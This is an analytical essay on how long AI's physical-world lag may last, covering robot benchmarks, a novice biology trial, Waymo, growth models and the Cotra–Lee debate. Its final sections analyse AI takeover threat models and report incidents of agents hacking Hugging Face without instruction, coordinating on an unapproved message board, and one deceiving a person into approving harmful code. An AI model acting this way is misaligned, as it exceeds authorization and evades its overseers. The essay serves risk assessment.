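*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, with 456 hard tasks and many kinds of simulated robot. It let eight agents choose whether to control the robot directly, write a program for it or train a policy. When the agents could use only the robot's sensors, GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 25% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 24%. None of the other five did much better than 10%. The test excludes tasks that a smaller OpenAI model could already solve, so these agents would score higher on a less selective set.

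For 391 of the tasks, the team also gave agents the simulator's complete data and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 30% from sensors alone. To find out why, the team ran it again with the advantages added separately and together. The success rate was 28% with neither, 45% with the exact position of every object, 53% with restarts and 68% with both.

Knowing exact positions helped with coarse steps, such as grasping an object or putting it in a container, which agrees with the improvement Berman and colleagues got from their marker. It hardly helped with precise steps, such as fitting parts tightly together. GPT-6 Astra had failed at a precise step in 91 tasks. It solved 19% of these when it simply tried again, 21% when it also knew the exact positions and 36% when it could restart. Across all eight agents, the failure rate for assembling parts was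 34% with full access to the simulator and 80% without it.

This difference helps explain why agents are so much better at software, where they can rerun a failed program from the same starting point with almost no effort. A robot that has bent a pin can't restart from the same state. Practising in a simulator first would help only if the simulated contact were realistic, which it often isn't.

The simulation normally paused while an agent worked out its next move. On 54 tasks run both with and without these pauses, removing them reduced GPT-6 Astra's successes from 23 to 17 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4. An agent can try to get around this by training a faster policy. In a football match between simulated humanoids, agents with a graphics processor and training software won 4 of 20 attempts, each time using a policy they had trained. Agents without these tools won none of 20. So an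 agent can sometimes build a control skill it lacks, although these agents also had copies of the match to train on and an example of how to start.

Wang and colleagues tested the agents only in simulation and gave each one attempt per test. The results also depend on the software around the model, so a low score may partly reflect that software. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of the tasks in OpenAI's own coding software but 22% in Anthropic's.

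### Novices in a laboratory

People already have capable hands, so an agent that directs them may only need to supply knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks during 39 four-hour sessions, with unlimited attempts. The staff judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

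Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis it hadn't planned. It estimated that language models make a person about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and some harm, but not a threefold improvement.

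Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one basic task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

Lack of use doesn't explain the small effect, since participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and those who used them more did no better on the basic task. In a task that involved choosing materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones, which is an error of knowledge rather than manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey practical technique better than text. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a photograph,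 so the models had no images of their work.

The trial used no models released after August 2025. Participants could initially choose from systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they would help. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make real work harder.

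### Whether instructions can replace practice

Both groups in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to repeat the tasks, so the trial tested advice combined with practice. Over half of the people without language models mastered the basic task, which the team had expected to be difficult for anyone without a mentor. This shows that novices can learn some manual skills from public instructions and repetition. More than nine in ten people in each group failed the full sequence, and the trial can't show whether the cause was missing skill, bad advice or lack of time.

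Project Fetch shows more clearly what an AI system can replace, which in this case was technical knowledge but not practised control. The volunteers didn't know how to connect to a robot or read its sensors. Claude first helped them do this and later did it without them. The volunteers learned to guide the ball by controlling the robot manually in less than a day, but Opus 4.7 could not write a program that guided the ball.

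The benefit in manual trades could differ from that in a laboratory. A mechanic who can already use the tools may need only a diagnosis, which a language model can give in words, but a beginner learning to solder has to learn what the right movement feels like. Neither Project Fetch nor the laboratory trial tested repair or assembly by hand, or a model that watches through a camera and corrects a person's movements as they work. With such a model, novices would not need to know what to ask.

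Researchers could measure how far instructions can replace practice by giving randomly chosen novices live guidance from a 2026 model and comparing their work with that of experienced workers on the same jobs. Comparing them only with unguided novices would show whether the guidance helps, but not how much skill it replaces.

An agent that can hire an experienced worker doesn't need to teach anyone. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop while people did the physical work. The project tested whether a model could manage a business over a long period, not whether it could direct skilled labour. To use skilled workers, an agent would have to find them, pay or deceive them, and check work that it can't do itself. The novice trial tested none of these abilities, since its participants had already agreed to take part and independent staff checked their results.

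## How long the physical lag may last

The total lag between digital and physical AI is the capability lag plus the deployment lag plus the scale lag, minus any overlap. Suppose robots needed five years to match people in tests, three more to become reliable and affordable, and ten more to spread through every industry. If each stage began only after the previous one ended, the total would be 18 years. But makers already ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, long before the robots can do most jobs. If companies expanded production for five years while engineers were still improving the robots, the total would fall to 13 years.

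Published forecasts cover different parts of this total. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI cover all three lags, but they count from today, so they also include any time AI still needs to match people at digital work. Models of industrial growth usually assume that AI can already control robots as well as people can, so they cover little except the scale lag.

The capability lag is the hardest to model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI's computing power grows about 22% a year and a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one. AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. The gap of about 80 years follows entirely from those two assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years. The example is only an illustration and leaves out the shortage of robot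 data.

### What self-sufficient AI would require

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, such systems would need robots to maintain and eventually replace their power stations, buildings and chips. They could run some extra copies by making their software more efficient. To grow further, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

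An AI system could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. If everyone died while people were still building and repairing the power stations, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running. Cotra's milestone therefore includes the deployment and scale lags as well as the capability lag. She expects deployment to be quick inside the AI industry, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating their own research, and they could take over parts of the supply chain that moved too slowly.

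Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a formal model.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Their main disagreement is about whether general-purpose robots will replace specialised ones. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path as digital work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Later, language models trained on very broad data learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Robots trained broadly enough might also learn mining, construction and machine repair together, including rare tasks that nobody would pay to automate one by one.

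Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper for most work. A company can bolt an arm to the factory floor, let it do 95% to 99% of a job, and pay someone to bring the parts and deal with breakdowns. Automating the rest then saves very little. The remaining tasks are also spread around the world. If a product needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there to do what the robots can't.

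Today's working robots fit Lee's description. Vulcan and Stretch each do one kind of job, with staff nearby to handle exceptions. But companies would use specialised robots now even if Cotra is right, because general-purpose ones are still unreliable. The better test will be what companies buy once a general-purpose robot can do several jobs well.

Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they need. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that may not be written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

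Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because chip production is a bottleneck and expanding it would be very profitable. She also expects future systems to be better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but he suspects existing factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. The profit motive is also weaker for a small supplier of valves or cleaning fluid than for a chip factory. Cotra's forecast depends on general-purpose robots working well, because she relies on them to cover such suppliers.

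Lee's other concern is durability. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He estimates that going from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. This covers only the deployment and scale lags, and Lee thinks such a prototype is still far away.

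Part of Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on robots of this kind. She thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do this, but he thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

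Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, but most of those robots went to entertainment and research. He is also watching cost and repairability, but there is little public data on either. Cotra would like someone to work out how many people the AI supply chain needs and track the number over time. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

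### What Waymo's history suggests

Lee bases much of his forecast on self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the longest record. Narayanan notes that it began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. According to Lee, its software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once it worked. Waymo (2024) reported a total of just over 1 million trips by February 2024. It was providing 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Weekly rides therefore doubled about every seven months. In February, Waymo (2026) announced $16 billion in new investment and plans for more than 20 additional cities.

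The number of cars has grown more slowly. Waymo had just over 3,000 in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, when it recalled all of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At that pace, the fleet doubles about every 19 months and would reach a million cars in about 12 years. This is within the 10 to 20 years Lee gives for a working machine to spread widely, although a million cars is far fewer than 100 million robots.

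Waymo's chief executive said to expect one million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In November, the company still reported only "over half a million". FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, a machine-written forecast, gives a median of 650,000 for the next figure Waymo reports. It also cites a rise in weekly driverless miles from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, so the service has probably kept growing.

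Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones, even after the company tried to fix the problem in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier failures, including driving into flooded streets and passing stopped school buses. Most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped using freeways in all its markets, for the second time in 2026, but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

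Despite these failures, the cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in Waymo's own analysis of 270 million miles. A machine can therefore be safer than a person on average and still face restrictions because it makes mistakes that people rarely make.

Robots in factories could spread faster than driverless taxis. A factory owner can keep people away from the machines, doesn't need a city's permission to use them, and usually risks a broken part rather than a death. Self-driving trucks are already common in remote mines for similar reasons. But Waymo could buy reliable cars from established manufacturers and had to automate only one job, driving, while companies developing general-purpose robots still have to improve the hands and joints and make the robots capable of many jobs. Waymo's record supports a deployment lag of many years for physical work in public places,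 but the lag could be much shorter in a fenced-off factory.

### Adoption after a breakthrough

Narayanan thinks the lag in robots' capabilities may be short, but that companies would take a long time to make use of a breakthrough even if it came tomorrow. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. He suspects breakthroughs in robotics may spread especially slowly because the infrastructure to support them doesn't exist yet.

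Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doubts that slow adoption matters much. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and that businesses and consumers adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He considers a few years of delay negligible because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

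That is reasonable if the question is when an automated economy will exist. It doesn't help estimate the length of the lag, because a few years of slow adoption could make up much of it. Generative AI is also a poor precedent, since people could start using chatbots on phones they already owned.

The early evidence from humanoid robots is mixed. Agibot's set-up times on a tablet production line fell from months to a week or two, which suggests a factory can adopt a proven robot much faster than it could convert from steam to electricity. But a new kind of task may again take months to set up, and there are many kinds of task.

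### Three stages of industrial growth

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen once AI could automate human labour. They expect physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, and to grow more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less.

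In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them as they worked, improve factory processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three gains and round down from 12: individual workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and people who lose office jobs double the number of manual workers.

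The factor of three comes from the gap between the best firms and the average one. Some of that gap exists because the best firms have better equipment, which advice can't supply. A worker who assembles twice as many cars also needs twice as much steel, so output would rise tenfold only if mines, power stations and machinery kept up. Binder estimates that electricity generation alone would take about four years to double after the arrival of AGI, and another two to double again. But this stage needs no new robots, so it could begin before the capability lag ends and speed up the construction of robot factories.

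The second stage begins when robots can do all the work needed to make more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double about every year at first, though their appendix ends with the more cautious "a few years".

They then expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In related industries, costs typically halve after one to five doublings of production. If it takes half as much work to make a robot, the same robots can make new ones twice as fast.

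In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things because small objects are quicker to make. Fairly complex organisms can multiply quickly, as with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Extrapolating from falling costs, Davidson and Hadshar get doubling times from a few days to less than a second by the time robots reach the limit of Earth's energy supply. Nobody could build robots or their factories in less than a second, so the extrapolation must fail at some point. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. Even if such speeds are possible, they would come at the end of the scale lag, after robots were abundant.

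### How to get a doubling time of one year

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method asks how quickly factories could make more factories. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar write "bn" for both figures, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If manufacturers put all that value into new factories, the total would double in:

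5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This division slightly overestimates the doubling time, because the new factories would also start producing. With continuous reinvestment, capital would grow by 2.6 / 5.4 = 48% a year and double in ln 2 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. If 10% of the equipment wore out each year, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The assumption about management is the least certain part of the calculation.

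Their second method estimates how soon a humanoid could earn back its cost. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because companies would have to build new factories quickly, then shorten it again because AI would replace expensive human planning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes a $100,000 robot that pays for itself in under six months, and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow.

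Today's robots are much less productive than this. The humanoids at ZhaoFeng load parts at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed. A robot working 20 hours a day at that speed would do about as much as one person on an eight-hour shift. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in two and a half years, not counting electricity, repairs or the staff who deal with its mistakes.

### Binder's calculation

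Binder uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, as well as the equipment and buildings each one uses. He calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced workers and the industries reinvested all their output. The standard equation for this is:

x = Ax + Rx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of every industry, Ax is the materials they use up, Rx is the replacements for worn-out equipment, B is the equipment and buildings needed for each unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. In an economy with only one product, if half of output goes on materials, the equipment is worth two thirds of a year's output, and 5% of it wears out each year, then g = 0.5 / 0.667 − 0.05 = 0.70. Output then doubles in about a year.

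Binder estimates that the real economy's doubling time would also be about a year, or "well under two years" with construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his essay, gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year when each industry has its own construction delay. But that figure assumes factories run at emergency rates instead of normal ones. Growth would also be slower if people consumed half the output (a doubling every 20 months) or stopped using fossil fuels (closer to two years).

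The economy as a whole would take longer to double, because the automated part would start from almost nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this by having the existing economy invest a share s of its output in the automated part each year. If the automated part starts at zero and needs capital worth κ years of output, it matches the old economy after:

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/s)

With g = 0.68, and assuming κ = 3, this takes about 5.5 years if 5% of output goes into automation and 3.6 years if 20% does, so quadrupling the investment shortens the time by only about two years. On these assumptions, the scale lag would last at least several years even if perfect robots existed today.

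The agreement between Binder's result and Davidson and Hadshar's is only weak evidence that a doubling time of one year is right, because the two results are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting that they compare the value of factories with the value of their output, and both calculations use US government data.

Both calculations also start after the capability lag has ended. Binder argues that there would be almost no capability lag, because an AI system that could do every remote job would need enough real-time control and spatial reasoning to operate a robot too. He adds that the hardware is good enough, because people have done skilled work through remotely controlled machines since the 1940s.

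He may be right under such a demanding definition of AGI. But the capability lag would then come before AGI instead of disappearing, because AI could do nearly all office work and still not meet his definition. Today's language models write software far better than they control a robot arm. The RoboDojo tests support Binder's point about hardware, though only for tasks that suited the arms.

### Objections to such fast growth

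Some economists think a few jobs AI can't do would hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose two tasks matter equally and total output is 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done. If both start at 1 and robots increase X₁ without limit, total output never exceeds 2.

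Binder replies that workers whose jobs disappear could move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. That would take more than four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This is a good defence of fast growth, though it assumes that people can learn those tasks and are willing to move to where the work is. It doesn't show that AI could become self-sufficient, because a single essential task that only people can do would prevent that.

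Another objection concerns diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises models in which output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is capital and α is at least 1. If α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, though perhaps not soon. With α = 0.9 and a constant share of output reinvested, capital would have to grow about a thousandfold before its growth rate halved. The objection is therefore much stronger against weekly doubling in the distant future than against yearly doubling in the first decade.

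Raw materials could become a problem sooner. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on growth. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that extracting today's production of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Electronics makers could use less gold, but mining's small share of output doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a shortage of even a cheap material can stop production if a product needs it and nothing can replace it. Davidson and Hadshar answer that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, though the economy has also never doubled every year.

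### From 62,500 robots to 100 million

A simple example shows how much the scale lag depends on the growth of production. If makers build P robots in the first year and production grows by a factor of r each year, the total after n years is:

P(rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)

If manufacturers build 62,500 humanoids in 2026, one of the higher forecasts, and double production every year, they will have built a total of 64 million by the end of 2035 and will pass 100 million during 2036, about ten years from now. The table gives the number of years from the start of 2026. The last two columns count only robots that still work.

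| Production doubles every | 100 million built | 100 million working, if each lasts two years | 100 million working, if each lasts one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18.7 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
| Year | 10.6 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| Six months | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

While production is doubling every year, short lifetimes cause little delay, because most robots are new. Short lifetimes matter much more once growth stops. Keeping 100 million robots at work would take 100 million new ones a year if each lasted one year, but only 10 million if each lasted ten. If every robot wore out after a week, as in Lee's example of the failing elbow motor, makers would need to produce 5.2 billion a year, a rate that yearly doubling would take about 17 years to reach. Repairing the motor would be cheaper, which is why Lee emphasizes repairability.

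Doubling every year for a decade would be exceptional. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high. If humanoids grew at that faster rate, they would reach 100 million in about 19 years, near the top of Lee's range. AI-run factories might speed up growth, but makers would have to rely on human workers for most of the early doublings.

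The result also depends on how many robots are needed. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, not hundreds of millions. Yearly doubling would produce 5 million in a little over six years, while a billion would take about 14. Not all of them have to be humanoids, so existing industrial arms and self-driving trucks would shorten the time. But if only a tenth of the humanoids built in 2026 can do useful work, the useful total would be more than three doublings behind the total in the table.

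### Which lag AI research could shorten

AI systems that can do research would probably shorten the capability lag more than the scale lag. Much of the work needed to improve a robot policy is digital, such as designing training methods, building better simulators and labelling recordings. Coding agents already write tools for controlling robot arms, and some have trained control policies in simulation. Developers can also send a better policy to every compatible robot as a software update.

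Tests on real robots would limit the gain from faster digital research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the capability lag would otherwise last six years, half spent on digital research and half on collecting recordings and running physical trials. Making the digital research ten times faster would cut the total to 3.3 years. If the scale lag would otherwise last ten years, with one year spent on design, making the design ten times faster would cut it only to 9.1 years, because most of the time goes on construction. Davidson and Hadshar say a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and under a year when people really try.

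Research could shorten the scale lag in other ways. Engineers working with AI might design a robot with fewer parts, or one that existing car factories could make. Convincing laboratory progress would also attract investment. Companies would then build factories before the robots were ready, and the two lags would overlap more. If Cotra's tiny self-replicating machines turned out to be possible, most of the scale lag could disappear, because these machines would need few of the factories that humanoids need.

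Without such machines, AI would have very few robots to operate even after a sudden breakthrough in control. If every humanoid shipped in 2025 and 2026 became as capable as a person, there would still be fewer than 100,000 of them.

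## Which threat models the lag bounds

The lag in robotics can prevent only catastrophes that require capable robots. Describing each catastrophe as a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause it, helps identify which ones those are. A threat model is bounded if it includes a step that AI can't yet carry out, either alone or through others.

### A test for each step

The test asks four questions about every step:

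1. Can software do it alone?
2. Could an AI system do it with machines that already exist, such as a power company's remotely operated switches?
3. Could an AI system hire, deceive or coerce people to do it?
4. Does it take a large number of capable robots?

The physical lag bounds a step only if software, existing machines and people can't do it between them.

A plan needs all of its steps, so the hardest one sets the bound. If the steps become possible in the years t₁ to tₙ, the earliest date for the whole plan is:

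T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose a plan has three steps, which become possible in 2026, 2028 and 2045. The plan can't succeed before 2045, however easy the other steps are. But if another way to do the last step becomes possible in 2032, that bound moves to 2032. Nobody can be confident in a bound without looking hard for other ways to do the step that sets it.

Whether a step needs robots also depends on what the rest of the plan does to people. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres today. AI would need robots for that job if an attack killed the technicians, but not if they survived and were willing to work.

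| Threat model | Hardest physical work | Who or what can do it now | Does the lag bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | Software | No |
| Mass persuasion | None | Software | No |
| Runaway AI research | Running data centres | Existing machines and staff | No, but chip supply may slow it |
| Weapons development | Laboratory or engineering work | Skilled people | Only if skilled people won't help |
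| Armed seizure of power | Controlling people and places by force | Armed people | Only if armed people won't obey |
| Replacing all human labour | Nearly every manual job | Most of the workforce | Yes |
| Surviving human extinction | Running mines, chip factories and power stations | Tens of millions of people | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means that the shortage of capable robots won't prevent AI from causing the catastrophe. Good defences or the limits of current models may still prevent it.

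### Cyberattack, persuasion and runaway research

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. About 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). They coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

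The incident took place entirely in software, so it is strong evidence that agents can carry out an intrusion without physical skill. It is weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a security test, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The independent evidence also covers only part of what happened. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI covered the whole period in less depth in its own report, where it called the episode the "first known case" of a group of agents attacking without authorization.

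The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a person into approving harmful code. The person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

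Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. But similar behaviour has appeared at more than one laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that by May, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

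Mass persuasion needs text, sound and video, and accounts to spread them, all of which software can supply. The hard part is getting people to change what they do, and better robots wouldn't help with that. AISI's incident is weak evidence of how well AI could do it, because one agent failed to persuade one suspicious person, while a campaign aimed at millions might need only a small share of them to respond.

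Runaway AI research means AI systems improving AI faster and faster with little human help. Agents could design the experiments, write the code and run it in existing data centres. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for AI in any field. AI reaches "adequacy" when the field could make at least some progress with no people in it. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up, as in chess.

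Cotra thinks that if AI companies lost all their researchers today, progress would probably stop within weeks. She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, though these dates are her best guesses and don't come from a model. At parity, AI would do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do it now.

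AI research could pass all three thresholds without robots, but it would need a large number of chips, and people will have to build the chip factories until robots can. The physical lag therefore wouldn't stop runaway research from starting, but it might slow the research once it had used all the available chips.

Runaway research needs no robots, and it could also shorten the lag. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. She thinks the remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. If she is right, the lag would be a weaker bound on threat models that require robots.

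### Weapons development and armed seizure of power

Without capable robots, an AI system would need skilled people to develop a weapon. Unskilled helpers were probably a poor substitute in 2025, since the trial with laboratory novices found no clear benefit from the models of the time. Newer models may instruct people better. The lag gives much less protection against a government or other group that already employs skilled people and uses AI to speed up their work.

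Seizing power by force requires somebody to guard buildings and arrest opponents. Armed forces already have drones that an AI system might be able to fly, but people maintain and load them. For now, an AI system or a person using one would need obedient soldiers or police to seize a country, and they can stop the attempt by refusing.

Automated forces would remove this protection. Cotra thinks every country would depend on a fully automated military by the time AI production (the whole supply chain of chips, factories and power stations) reached supremacy, and that AI systems could then take over easily. The protection could disappear much sooner in a country that automated its forces first. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for military technology that cheap robot labour makes possible, and say a country with a lead in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive advantage.

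AI might not need an automated army to take over. In her January essay, Cotra says AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for essential physical work. In that case, the main obstacle would be people's unwillingness to cooperate.

### Threat models that need self-sufficient AI

All three lags would have to end before AI could replace all human labour, because that would take robots in nearly every industry, from farming to plumbing. The danger is that people would then lose the power that comes from being needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, described this danger in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

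AI systems would need fewer robots to survive human extinction, because they have no use for restaurants or hospitals. They would still need the mines, factories and power stations that keep their chips running. If they killed everyone before they could operate these themselves, Cotra says, "they would be taking themselves down with us". Forecasts of how long it will take AI to reach that point range from ten years (Cotra) to fifty (Lee).

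Self-sufficiency may not arrive on a clear date. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the physical work, humans do scattered tasks, and nobody knows whether AI could manage without people.

### How many people AI depends on

Nobody has measured how many people it takes to keep AI running. Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee agreed. To get a better estimate, someone would have to go through the whole supply chain and record what people and machines do at each stage.

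AI becomes self-sufficient when it no longer needs any people, but the danger could increase much earlier. Cotra says threat models differ greatly depending on whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

For example, if an AI system needs 30 million people, it needs the cooperation of about one person in 270 worldwide. They work in many countries, and nobody could force them all to work in secret. If it needs only 3,000 people, or one in 2.7 million, they could live at a single guarded site, and the system might recruit them from people who already sympathised with its aims.

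How easily AI could replace each person matters as well as how many people it needs. Suppose it needed 1,000 particular specialists, and each was 99% likely to cooperate, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would cooperate is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If any 1,000 people would do, AI could easily replace anyone who refused. Cotra therefore also asks whether the remaining people would need expertise or could follow instructions from an AI system that had it.

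Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. His forecast implies that AI could stop depending on human expertise long before it stops depending on human physical labor.

But when Cotra asked whether millions of robots might need only a few thousand people to help them at that stage, Lee said no, because of scattered jobs such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. If machines took over 99% of the work that 30 million people do now, 300,000 people would still have to do the rest. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of it. The AI industry is also growing, so the number of people it needs could rise even as each task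 needs fewer of them.

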